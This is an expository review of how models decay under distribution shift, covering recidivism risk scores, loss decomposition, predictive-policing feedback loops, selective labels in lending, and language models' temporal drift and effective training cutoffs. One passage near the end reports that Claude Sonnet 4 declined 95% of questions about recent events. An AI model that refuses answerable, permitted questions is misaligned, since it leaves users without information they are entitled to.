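Courts use risk scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole, where an inflated score can deprive someone of liberty. These tools often sort people into relative tiers, but people in the highest tier may not pose a high risk in absolute terms. The predicted probabilities of a tool trained on one generation should therefore be checked against the outcomes of the next. Montana and colleagues note that New York City used a pretrial tool developed in 2003 without updating it until 2020.

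They recommend more frequent updates, more weight on recent cases, and features that measure the social changes affecting a whole generation. Such features may be hard to find, since adding neighbourhood census data from several ages did not reduce the error. In an essay for Vital City, Sampson argues that models need to be updated and also need to account for how the meaning of risk factors changes between generations.

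Updating also has a built-in delay. A model that predicts arrests between ages 17 and 24 can learn only from people who have reached 24, so its newest complete cases are people who turned 17 about seven years earlier. A shorter prediction period reduces the delay.

The study covers one city and samples the general population, not defendants, so the size of the error may differ for tools used in court. Many of the declines in arrests have also since stopped or reversed, and a model trained during a decline could underestimate risk, rather than overestimate it, after arrests rise.

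An arrest depends on the police as well as on the person arrested. Earlier work on the same data attributed the difference between cohorts about equally to changes in behaviour and in law enforcement. Drug arrests in Chicago fell steeply while drug use, according to Sampson, stayed flat. But excluding drug arrests from the analysis gave nearly identical results, so drug arrests alone cannot account for the error.

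### Dividing a loss between the two shifts

A developer who finds that a model has become less accurate needs to know whether the inputs or their relation to the outcomes caused the loss. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide the loss by comparing old and new cases with similar inputs. Let L_old(x) and L_new(x) be a fixed model's average loss at input x in the two periods. The change in its overall loss is then

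(E_shared[L_old] − E_old[L_old]) + E_shared[L_new − L_old] + (E_new[L_new] − E_shared[L_new])

The subscript on E shows the input distribution used for the average. The shared distribution gives most weight to inputs that are common in both periods. Its density is proportional to p_old p_new / (p_old + p_new), where p_old and p_new are the input densities in the two periods.

The middle term is the loss from concept shift, since it changes the relation between inputs and outcomes while holding the inputs fixed. The first and last terms come from covariate shift. The first is large when hard cases already in the training data have become more common, and the last is large when the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

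The method has six steps:

1. Compute the model's average loss on held-out old cases and on labelled new ones.
2. Compute α, the share of new cases in the two sets combined.
3. Train a second classifier to estimate π(x), the probability that a case with input x is new.
4. Give each old case a weight of π(x) and each new case a weight of 1 − π(x), both divided by (1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x)) to correct for unequal sample sizes.
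5. Use these weights to compute the average loss on the shared distribution, once from the old cases and once from the new.
6. Subtract neighbouring averages to get the three terms.

Suppose a retention model misclassifies 10% of full-time and 30% of part-time students in the old data, and 15% and 35% in the new data. Part-time students also grow from 20% to 50% of the intake, and the overall error rises from 14% to 25%. The shared distribution is 68% full-time. Moving from the old intake to the shared distribution adds 2.3 percentage points of error, concept shift adds 5.0, and moving from the shared distribution to the new intake adds 3.7. Concept shift therefore accounts for 5 of the 11 points and the change in intake for the other 6.

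Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data, predicting whether people had jobs. They constructed each shift themselves, so they knew what the method should find.

| Training data | Target | Main cause found | Remedy | Target accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education | Maryland | Changed relation | Add education as a feature | 61% → 70% |
| Only people aged 25 or under | All ages | Inputs missing from training | Collect data on all ages | 66% → 73% |
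| Too many people aged 25 or under | All ages | Hard cases more common | Reweight existing data | 69% → 80% |

The first row shows that the division depends on which inputs the developer records. People in Maryland are better educated on average, and education affects employment. If the features leave out education, this difference appears as a change in the relation between the features and employment. The remedy for a concept shift may therefore be a new feature instead of new training data.

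*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses a simpler division into two terms, changing the inputs first and then the relation. In the student example, this division attributes 6 points to the inputs and 5 to the relation. The paper's method then searches for subgroups above a chosen size that lose much more than the average, which would suit a college where only one group of students has changed.

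These methods need outcomes for a representative sample of recent cases. Many institutions have outcomes only for the people they selected.

### When decisions determine which outcomes are recorded

A lender must grant a loan to learn whether the applicant repays it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes this feedback, where a model's decisions select its later training data, from feedback where a decision changes the outcome itself. When decisions select the data, an error can persist even if the population never changes.

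*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) illustrates a feedback loop with a model of one police officer and two neighbourhoods. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by neighbourhood. Each day the officer draws a ball, patrols that neighbourhood and returns the ball. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes in. Crimes in the other neighbourhood that day add no balls.

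Suppose police divide patrols between areas A and B in proportion to recorded crimes, add each crime they discover to the record, and are equally likely to discover one on a patrol in either area. The long-run share of patrols in A follows a beta distribution set by the initial crime counts. If the old records contain nine crimes in A and one in B, the expected share for A stays at 90%, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. With 90 and 10 old records, the standard deviation is only 3 points. A longer record therefore keeps the model closer to its initial error, and the new data appear to confirm that error.

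Ensign and colleagues prove that if the discovery rates differ, the share of patrols sent to the neighbourhood with the higher rate goes to 100% with certainty. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, B should get 52.4% of patrols. But the ratio of new B records to new A records is, on average, 1.1 times the ratio already in the urn, so the imbalance keeps growing.

That limit can take extremely long to reach. If the urn started with one ball of each colour and always changed by its expected amount, B would reach 90% only after A had accumulated about 3.5 billion records. For rates this close, the starting records and early chance events matter much more. Forgetting old records speeds up the feedback, because the total stops growing and each new record keeps its influence. If 1% of records disappeared each day, B would reach 90% in about six years under the same assumptions. A shorter training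 window, which helps against drift, can therefore make this kind of feedback worse.

Crimes that residents report reduce the problem, because they come in from both neighbourhoods wherever the officer goes. In an example based on estimated drug use in two areas of Oakland, the area with more drug use should get 56.7% of patrols. If the urn is updated only with crimes that officers discover, that area gets every patrol. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives it about 60%. This small error depends on the generous assumption that residents report crimes at the true rate in both areas.

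The direction of the bias can also vary between cities. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found feedback both in predictive systems and in the older practice of sending officers to known hot spots. Predictive systems were fairer and more accurate at first, but their bias grew faster. In some cases they sent too many officers to White neighbourhoods, whereas earlier work on Oakland found excess policing of minority neighbourhoods.

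### Correcting for selective records

The correction that Ensign and colleagues propose is to discard some discovered crimes before they enter the training data. After a discovery in A, the system keeps the record with a probability equal to B's share of patrols, and vice versa. If s is A's share and λ_A and λ_B are the discovery rates, the chance of adding a record on a given day is

s λ_A (1 − s) for A and (1 − s) λ_B s for B

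The factor s(1 − s) appears in both, so new records arrive in the ratio λ_A : λ_B, regardless of how patrols were divided. With equal rates and 90% of patrols in A, A produces nine times as many discoveries as B, but the system retains equal numbers from each and discards 82% of the total. Weighting each record by the inverse of its neighbourhood's patrol share would serve the same purpose without discarding any. Reported crimes don't need this filter, because patrols do not determine whether they are recorded.

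The researchers also applied the filter to PredPol, a commercial system that predicts where crime will occur. In simulations of policing in Oakland, PredPol's predictions from unfiltered data varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct rates. With filtered data, they fluctuated around the correct ratio. The correction still assumes that patrols discover crime in proportion to its true rate. If officers record the same behaviour more often in one neighbourhood than in another, the filter does not remove that difference.

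Reweighting also requires some patrols in both places, because no weight can make up for records that don't exist. A lender that rejects everyone below a fixed score has no repayment records for those applicants. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example in which every applicant would repay, but the lender starts by accepting only the 10% with a certain feature. The model has no intercept and one coefficient, limited to values from 0 to B. With everyone's outcomes, the best coefficient would be 0. Retraining on accepted applicants raises it to B. If B is 3, the model gives rejected applicants a 5% chance of repaying.

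This restricted model is unrealistic, but the example shows that retraining on the newest data can make a model worse even when the population hasn't changed. Risk scores in criminal justice have a similar problem. If a court detains people because an outdated score is too high, it never observes whether they would have reoffended if released, so its data lack the cases most likely to reveal the error.

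Valdrighi and colleagues propose training on the rejected applicants' features and upper and lower limits on their probability of repaying. The lender minimises the ordinary loss on accepted applicants plus a pessimistic estimate of the loss on rejected ones. The resulting model is closer to one trained on full data when fewer applicants are rejected and the limits are narrower. In a lending simulation, the method nearly matched retraining with every outcome known. Old records can help narrow the limits if the relation between features and repayment has changed only slowly, because they may include outcomes for people whom an earlier model accepted and the current one would reject.

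## How does the age of its training text affect a language model?

A language model predicts text best when that text dates from about the same time as its training data. Its predictions get worse as the gap in years grows, more so when the test text is newer than the training data than when it is older. Fine-tuning on recent examples does not remove this effect. How much old text a developer should keep depends on the subject. The cutoff date a developer states is often a poor guide to what the model has learned.

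### One model for each year of the web

Thomas and colleagues measured how a language model's average log loss on the next token (a word or part of a word) depends on the age of the text. They pretrained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of three web collections, the longest of which runs from 2013 to 2025. All the models had the same design, and each trained on about 8.2 billion tokens. The researchers then tested every model on text from every year of its collection.

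Let L(s, t) be the loss on text from year t of a model trained on text from year s. The excess loss is

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

The subtraction is needed because text from some years is easier to predict. For example, web documents have become longer and more compressible, which changes the loss for every model. An excess loss of 0.05 means that perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is about 5% higher than for a model trained on text from the test year.

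In all three collections, the excess loss was smallest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly as the gap between training and test years widened. It grew faster when a model was tested on text from after its training year, which is always the case in deployment, than when it was tested on earlier text. One likely reason is that a recent crawl still contains many old pages.

Part of this shift comes from how the text was collected. In 2017 Common Crawl, the archive behind all three collections, began to cover many more websites, and the number of distinct sites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. Subject matter also changed most sharply that year. Text written by language models has probably added to the shift since late 2022, but most of the trends began long before then.

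### Old test scores are poor forecasts

A fixed model's performance also varies with the age of the test data. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, without web access, on benchmarks with dated items and grouped the scores by year. Both versions did worse on more recent papers in SCIDOCA, where a model must identify which papers a passage cites, but better on more recent articles in StreamingQA, which consists of questions about news articles.

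The rise on StreamingQA may occur because more of the later news is online. A training cutoff cannot explain it, since the articles all date from 2020 or earlier. The fall on SCIDOCA could be due to longer reference lists, which would make the task harder because the model chooses among all the papers that the source paper cites.

A benchmark score pooled over many years is a bad forecast of the next year's score. If a model scores 60, 64, 68 and 72 in successive years, the pooled score is 66, while the latest is 72 and continuing the trend would give 76. Thomas and colleagues compared forecasts of these kinds for 19 open models on 12 dated datasets. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

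| Forecast of the next score | Yearly scores | Monthly scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Latest score only | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Chronos-2, a forecasting model | 1.9 | 1.3 |

The gain was larger on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with release dates, where using the latest month instead of the average cut the error from 15.5 points to 8.5. The advantage remained when the researchers used only problems released after each model's cutoff, which matters because older problems might be easier for models that had trained on them.

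Pooled scores can also lead a developer to pick the wrong model. When the task was sorting research papers by subject, the pooled average favoured Llama-3.1-70B in all 11 target years, although Qwen3-32B was the best model in ten of them, because scores from before Qwen overtook Llama still dominated the average. With monthly data, using the latest score instead lowered the forecast error but picked the best model less often. Most of the improvement came from correcting errors that all the models shared, which does not change their ranking.

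### Does fine-tuning remove the effect of old pretraining?

Developers often fine-tune an existing language model on recent examples of their own task. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested whether this makes up for older pretraining text. They compared four models of 1.5 billion parameters that differed only in their pretraining text. Each used a version of C4, a filtered web collection, rebuilt from crawls up to 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022.

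The researchers fine-tuned each model separately on each year of five dated tasks, then tested it on every year. This let them vary the age of the pretraining text while holding the age of the fine-tuning examples fixed, or the reverse. The table shows the average drop in score for each year of gap.

| Task | Gap in pretraining text | Gap in fine-tuning examples |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a news article's publisher | 0.59 | 5.63 |
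| Summarising news | 0.73 | 2.91 |
| Political affiliation from tweets | 0.28 | 4.93 |
| Classifying names in tweets | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Classifying AI papers | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Average | 0.41 | 2.84 |

The effect persisted after fine-tuning and was statistically significant on all five tasks. A year of gap in the pretraining text lowered performance about a seventh as much as a year of gap in the fine-tuning examples, but pretraining text is usually much older. At 0.41 a year, the nine years between the oldest and newest models would lower performance by 3.7, which is more than the loss from using fine-tuning examples that are a year out of date. On the AI papers, the two gaps mattered equally.

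Ushio and Camacho-Collados compared existing language models on tweets and found no consistent benefit from pretraining text that covered the test period. The small size of the effect helps explain this. On the two Twitter tasks here, a three-year gap would lower performance by less than one point, and differences in size or design between the models could easily hide that.

As with the yearly web models, performance fell more steeply when the test data were newer than the pretraining text. But models pretrained on text up to 2022 did worse than earlier ones on data from the Obama years, so an old benchmark can understate how much a new model has improved.

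Longpre and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of 20 million parameters and found an average loss of 0.08 per year, with no consistent pattern across tasks. They suggest that small models lack the capacity to pick up subtle signs of when a text was written. If so, the loss could be even larger in today's models, but two model sizes are too few to show a trend.

### How much old text should an updated model keep?

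Pretraining a model from scratch is expensive, so a developer may prefer to continue training an existing one as new text arrives. Training only on the new text tends to make the model worse on the old text, which researchers call forgetting. Replay counters this by mixing older data into each round of training. A researcher can then vary the share of old text while keeping everything else the same.

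In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 114 monthly releases of Common Crawl, from May 2013 to July 2024. They started with 110 billion tokens from the first month, then updated the model on each later month in turn, using about 2.9 billion tokens per update. The initial training on 2013 text therefore used a quarter of the total token budget, whether or not the later updates replayed older text.

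Let α be the share of each update that comes from the current month. The rest is divided equally among all earlier months. The researchers compared three settings:

- with no replay, α = 1;
- with moderate replay, α = 1/2;
- with heavy replay, α = 1/t in month t, so the current month gets no more than any other.

In the last month, heavy replay gives new text less than 1% of the update.

To judge the results, they trained a reference model from scratch on all 114 months. If E(i, j) is the log perplexity on month j of a model updated up to month i, and E*(j) is that of the reference model, the regret is

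R(i, j) = E(i, j) − E*(j)

A regret of 0.10 means a perplexity about 10% higher than the reference model's, and a negative regret means a lower perplexity. The average of R over all pairs with j = i measures how well each update captures the current month, and the average over earlier months (j < i) measures forgetting.

The next table shows the average regret at each update. The last column is for models retrained from scratch about every two years, which took 2.6 times as much computation in total.

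| Test text | No replay | Moderate replay | Heavy replay | Periodic retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | −0.011 | 0.007 | 0.044 | 0.037 |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 | 0.057 |
| Stack Overflow answers | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| Mathematics answers | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 | −0.028 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.008 |

Compared with no replay, heavy replay raised perplexity by about 13% on the documentation for PyTorch, a programming library from 2016, and 4% on Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions. It lowered perplexity by about 5% on mathematics and 3% on NumPy, another programming library, which dates from 1995.

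Li and colleagues conclude that replay hurts on subjects that change quickly and helps on those that change slowly. This pattern is consistent with outdated text misleading the model, but does not show that it did. Each update has a fixed number of tokens, so every old page takes the place of a new one. Crawls from before 2016 contain nothing about PyTorch, so replaying them leaves fewer tokens for pages that cover it, even if everything in the old crawls is still true. In the earlier example of estimating an average, the developer added old data without reducing the recent sample.

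It is also hard to separate the effect of how fast a subject changes from the effect of how much the old crawls contain about it. For mathematics, the most useful crawls were from before February 2016. Without replay, the models' predictions of NumPy documentation improved until 2016 and then got worse until 2024, because material on NumPy was most prominent in the earlier crawls. Old text may help with these two subjects partly because the old crawls contain more text about them. Stack Overflow is better evidence for an effect of age, since the site already existed when the crawls began and replay still harmed performance there.

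On general web pages, replay mainly prevented forgetting. The average regret on earlier months was 0.082 without replay, 0.007 with moderate replay and 0.001 with heavy replay. Moderate replay prevented nearly all of the forgetting and harmed performance on current text less than heavy replay did. Combined with a learning rate that declined over the whole run, moderate replay did as well as periodic retraining did on earlier months, and better on current and future months.

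Replay made little difference to general ability. On 22 standard tests that do not depend on dates, the final models scored 49.6% without replay, 50.1% with moderate replay and 49.4% with heavy replay. The other results are all differences in perplexity, because Li and colleagues found that accuracy tests that do depend on dates were too noisy at this scale. A 4% rise in perplexity might not visibly change an answer.

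Thomas and colleagues compared models trained from scratch on text from all past years with models trained from scratch on only the last five years. On general web text and biomedical papers, the models trained on recent text usually predicted the next year's text better. On arXiv papers, neither choice had a clear advantage. Every model was trained on the same number of tokens, so the shorter window did not reduce the amount of training data.

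One suggestion is to sample old text less often as it ages, rather than discard it. Recent test data can help decide how much to reduce the sampling. Across all three domains, the latest year's scores identified the better of the two training sets for the next year in 97% of cases. On general web text, scores from five years earlier did so in only 51% of cases, no better than chance.

The benefit of recent data is clearer when each labelled example is expensive. Thomas and colleagues simulated a limited budget for expert labels when fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to classify software vulnerabilities. Drawing the labelled examples from the latest year instead of from all earlier years raised accuracy on the next year's vulnerabilities by 2.6 percentage points on average, with gains in every year and at every budget they tried.

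### Why a stated cutoff can mislead

All of these experiments date web text by when a crawler collected it, but the text may be much older. Li and colleagues found that their models often predicted a given month's Wikipedia best several years after training on that month's crawl, even without replay. They suggest that Wikipedia pages reach the crawls late.

A model's training cutoff is hard to interpret. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, define a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version that the model fits most closely. To find it, they collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023. They computed a model's perplexity on each version, removed extreme values, averaged the rest for each month, and took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff. The method requires access to the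 probabilities that the model assigns to text, but not to its training data.

Three families of language models were trained on the Pile, which contains three copies of Wikipedia as it stood in March 2020. As expected, all three had their lowest perplexity on versions of Wikipedia from around that month. The RedPajama models had their lowest perplexity on versions from mid-2019, even though their training data included a complete copy from March 2023.

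Cheng and colleagues searched RedPajama's training data and found that more than 80% of its Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023, most of it through web crawls. A crawl from 2023 can contain Wikipedia text from as far back as 2016, because other websites copy articles and don't update them. RefinedWeb, another collection, excludes Wikipedia's own address but still contains many copies of Wikipedia articles.

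Developers normally remove duplicates, but their tools miss copies that differ slightly. Cheng and colleagues found pairs of documents that differed only in spacing or citation numbering. Old versions of an article tend to survive in several such variants, while the official recent copy appears once. ERM counts every copy, so the old versions have more weight in the average loss.

Removing duplicates more thoroughly can make a model's effective cutoff earlier. The Pythia models come in two versions, one trained on the Pile and one on a deduplicated Pile. Deduplication removed the extra copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia but left many older versions in the web crawls. The models trained on the deduplicated data had an earlier effective cutoff, with a less distinct minimum. If a developer wants a model to match a particular version, repeating that version in the training data is more effective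 than including it once.

The problem mainly affects sources that people revise. News articles rarely change once published, and the effective cutoffs of the Pile models for *The New York Times* articles matched the date of their last crawl. The same model can therefore be up to date on news but several years behind on an encyclopedia article or a tax rule.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tests models with questions instead of perplexity, so it also works for models that are available only through a company's service. A language model extracted candidate questions from news reports, and the researchers checked these by hand and kept 1,713 about unpredictable events from 2021 to 2025. The same language model graded each tested model's answers from 0 to 2, and an algorithm then searched for dates after which a model's average grade dropped abruptly.

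| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Cutoff the model gives when asked | Dates of detected drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |

Grades for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell from 0.72 to 0.19 ten months before its stated cutoff. Asking a model for its cutoff was even less reliable than using the stated one, because gpt-oss-120b gave a date two years before the drop.

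Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 up to February 2023, then 0.93 until December 2024 and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues think such partial cutoffs may correspond to separate phases of training. But 13 of their 35 models, from nine developers, show a drop in February 2023. A drop shared by so many models is more likely to come from the questions, which may get harder at that point, or from web text that all the developers used. The web text explanation would fit the findings on old copies, since web pages about an event keep accumulating for years after it.

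Refusals also make the grades harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the questions about events after December 2024. A developer can train a model to decline questions about recent events even if its training text covers them, so a low grade does not always mean that the information is missing.

### Models trained only on old text

The extreme case is a model trained on no recent text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, call such models "vintage" and hope that studying them will also improve understanding of language models in general. Their model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) reprints a sample answer with talkie's rules for visiting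 a lady, under which a man should leave one of his cards and call no more than once a fortnight in winter.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of British and American text published between 1700 and 1913. They compared it with talkie and two modern models on school science questions and on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Random guessing would score about 25%.

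| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Science, easy | Science, hard | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

Much of what a model learns from old text still applies, because much of school science and everyday life has not changed since 1930. On all three tests, talkie slightly outperforms GPT-2 XL, though it has eight times as many parameters. Both vintage models are far behind Qwen3-4B. Age is only one possible reason, because old text is also full of scanning errors and so scarce that TypewriterLM was trained on its whole collection more than twice.

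Part of the gap between TypewriterLM and GPT-2 XL is due to wording. Luo and colleagues selected HellaSwag scenes that do not depend on modern life, then had a modern language model rewrite some of them in the style of the 1800s, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while GPT-2 XL's fell from 48.2% to 41.2% and Qwen3-4B's from 66.2% to 54.0%. This narrowed the gap between TypewriterLM and GPT-2 XL from 12 points to about one. The result looks like covariate shift, although the rewritten set is smaller than the original, so the scenes are not exactly the same.

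Vintage models do much worse on facts, including those from their own period. Luo and colleagues asked about 1,744 historical events and required both the correct year and some further detail. The chat version of talkie answered 34.5% of the questions about events before its cutoff, and the best version of TypewriterLM answered 6.2%. These scores depend heavily on how well a model has learned to answer questions, since talkie scored only 2.9% before its training as a chatbot. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Introducing talkie*, reports that this training used questions and answers from reference works published before 1931. Luo and colleagues note that it also used feedback from a modern AI model, which can introduce modern habits of language.

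No model correctly answered more than 0.1% of the questions about events after the cutoff, by the same standard. The few exceptions show that recent text is hard to exclude. TypewriterLM produced some correct information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced the leak to library records that date a journal by its first issue, which let later volumes pass the filter. They also report that talkie correctly names the American president in 1936.

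Classical Chinese texts are harder to select by date because most of the digital versions carry none. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) first dated each book by the first dynasty its opening lines seemed to mention, which placed the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting collection, meant to end in 1840, contained very little from after 1644 apart from scattered modern material. Liu then redated the books with the help of a language model and trained a model with 983 million parameters on 12,262 of them.

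The two versions of the model were given a sentence to continue about the "fire-wheel carriage", a nineteenth-century term for the train. The first version's continuation identified it as what people now call a train. The second version, trained with most of the modern material removed, produced a continuation in which the carriage had the force of fire. This is a reasonable guess from the words, but nothing in it suggests a railway.

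To find Lüshi-1840's actual cutoff date, Liu used a history of the Qing dynasty, written between 1914 and 1927, that describes events year by year. Some passages are hard for any model to predict, so he divided Lüshi-1840's loss on each period by a modern model's loss on the same period. This ratio was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. The same ratio for other modern models hardly changed between these periods.

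Lüshi-1840's main sources for the Qing period are court chronicles, but scholars did not compile the chronicle of the reign that began in 1821 until 1856. A collection of books written before 1840 therefore contains little about the 1820s and 1830s. Modern models have the same problem over a shorter period, because much of what people write about an event appears years later.

Liu also tested how much a small amount of later text would help. He trained two smaller models on the same collection, but for one he added later court records and other books from after 1840, which increased the text by 2.7%. With the added text, the ratio rose by 16% after 1840 instead of 33%. The two models performed almost identically on every decade up to the 1810s and differed from the 1820s onwards, when the added records begin.

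In another test, the models had to choose a historical person's courtesy name, a second name that educated men took as adults, from four options. Lüshi-1840 was right for 82% of people who died before 1800 but only 35% of those born in 1840 or later. The smaller models scored 34% on the later group both with and without the added text, which did not help because court records seldom give courtesy names.

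## Why do language models give outdated answers when they have seen newer ones?

A language model can give an outdated answer for three reasons. The fact may have changed after the developer collected the training text. The model may have failed to learn the newer fact even though the text contained it. Or the model may have learned both versions but still be more likely to give the older one. Only the last two depend on the balance of the training data, because reweighting cannot add a fact that the data lack.

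The third cause is that a question without a date reads the same in every year. As the earlier averaging result predicts, a model fitted by ERM should then lean towards the answer most common in its training text. Experiments confirm that some models have learned both answers, but on the best available test this explains only a minority of the cases in which they favour the old one.

### When a model has learned both answers

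Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) looked for the third cause directly in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*. From Wikidata, a public database of facts, they took 8,746 cases between 2010 and 2024 in which one person replaced another as head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson or head coach. They then computed the probability a model assigned to each name after an undated question ("Who is the ...?") and after a question with a date from the newer person's term. They scored each name by its average log probability per token so that longer names were not at a disadvantage.

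A case counts as a conflict if the old name scores higher without the date and the new name scores higher with it. To exclude facts that a model had not learned, Hossain and colleagues kept only cases in which the new name scored at least −3 with the date, or about 5% probability per token. A model can meet this low threshold without ever producing the name unprompted.

The table shows the results for four open models. The last two columns give the share of conflicts in which adding text to the question put the new name ahead.

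| Model | Conflicts | Share of cases kept | Naming the year | Asking for the most up-to-date fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 101 | 4.1% | 61% | 42% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 248 | 7.1% | 78% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | 481 | 8.5% | 79% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 596 | 10.3% | 81% | 19% |

Naming the year worked much better than asking for the latest fact, which requires the model to work out which of its answers is current. However, the high success rate of naming the year is partly due to how cases were selected, because a case counted as a conflict only if a similar date cue had already changed the model's preferred answer.

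In every model, the old name scored higher than the new one in 53% to 54% of the 8,746 cases. Only about 2% of those cases were conflicts for the smallest model, and 13% for Llama. In the rest, the date either did not put the new name ahead or left it too improbable to pass the filter. A model that knew neither name would also be expected to score the old one higher about half the time. Missing knowledge therefore seems to be the bigger problem on this test, although the filter does not distinguish facts that came too late to be in the training data from facts the model saw and failed to learn.

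Hossain and colleagues do not present their rates as estimates of how often users get outdated answers. When the models wrote freely instead of scoring two given names, they often produced definitions or other text, and no intervention reliably made them produce the newer name. The four models were also small and had not been trained as chatbots.

Conflicts were most common for heads of state, at 6.6% to 23.5% depending on the model. Only six cases were conflicts in all four models. Mistral and Llama shared 193 conflicts, while the two Qwen models shared 38. Hossain and colleagues tentatively attribute this difference to how recent the training text was, but the Qwen models had far fewer conflicts overall. In both pairs, the shared conflicts were about 40% of the smaller model's total.

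### What happens inside the network

To find where the preference arises, Hossain and colleagues ran a model on dated and undated versions of a question, then copied the last token's activations at one layer from the dated run into the undated run. At the most effective layer, this switched the preference to the new name in 72% to 85% of conflicts. The effective layers were all in the upper part of the network, and Llama's most effective layer was among its last. Activations at that depth already contain most of the finished answer, so this is weak evidence of where the preference begins.

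A second test took the average change in activations that a date produces and added it to the undated run. In the larger Qwen model, this put the new name ahead in 62% of conflicts, against 18% for a random change of the same size. In Mistral the figures were 29% and 24%, so the evidence for a specific "date direction" is strong in some models and slight in others. Random changes reversed 18% to 31% of conflicts, which suggests that the two names often had similar scores. Some conflicts may therefore reverse with any rewording.

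A system that could recognise conflicts could add a date only where needed. But a detector trained on the activations had an AUC of 0.47 to 0.66 on new cases, where 0.5 is chance.

### Facts that changed after training

Detection works better for the first cause. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six chat models 3,511 questions about office-holders, coaches and owners, each specifying a year. The models' training text ended between September 2022 and June 2024. When asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, for example, Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel, who had left years earlier.

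A probe, a linear classifier that reads a network's activations, was trained to predict whether a fact had changed since the model's cutoff. Its AUC on facts it had not seen was 0.83 to 0.95. Methods based on the model's uncertainty or on signs of incorrectness scored 0.49 to 0.57, so a model can be as confident in an expired answer as in a current one. A separate probe distinguished outdated names from invented ones with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.99.

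The probe could have relied on the year in the question, since facts can only expire after the cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues therefore trained and tested it on post-cutoff years alone, which lowered the AUC by 0.07 on average. They also gave identical questions to pairs of models, one trained before a fact changed and one trained after. The probe score was higher for the earlier model in 97.5% to 99.8% of comparisons.

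No model can have learned of a change that happened after its training. The probe must be detecting something else, perhaps signs that the model's information about a fact is old or that facts of that kind change often. It can be used to flag answers that may be outdated, but the model still lacks the new ones.

### Revised medical evidence

In one medical test of language models, the newer answer was usually public before training ended. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) draws on reviews of medical research by Cochrane, which updates them as evidence accumulates. It identifies 512 questions on which the verdict changed. In 2011, for instance, reviewers could not tell whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but the 2019 update found that they may help a little.

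Eight models had to label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. They gave the outdated label 32% to 41% of the time. Random guessing among the three labels would give it 33% of the time, so these rates are weak evidence that the models remembered the old verdicts.

Vladika and colleagues also scored the same answers against the old labels and then the new ones. Six of the eight models matched the old labels better, but for most of them the difference was under three points. The comparison also depends on how readily a model admits uncertainty, because "Not enough information" made up 46% of the old labels and only 31% of the new ones. A model that gives that answer more often would therefore look more outdated.

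A larger set of 16,501 questions gives somewhat better evidence. Average scores were lower on reviews from each year after 2016 than on reviews from any earlier year. Vladika and colleagues put the models' training cutoffs at 2023, so missing text cannot explain a decline that began six years earlier.

The researchers propose that older reviews are better known because they have had more time to be repeated on the web. To check, they counted how often each review's title appears in Dolma, the public training corpus of OLMo 2. The counts fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest. This fits the explanation, but the researchers did not test whether the most-repeated reviews were the ones that led to outdated answers. OLMo 2, the only model whose training text they searched, gave the outdated label least often and matched the new labels better than the old.

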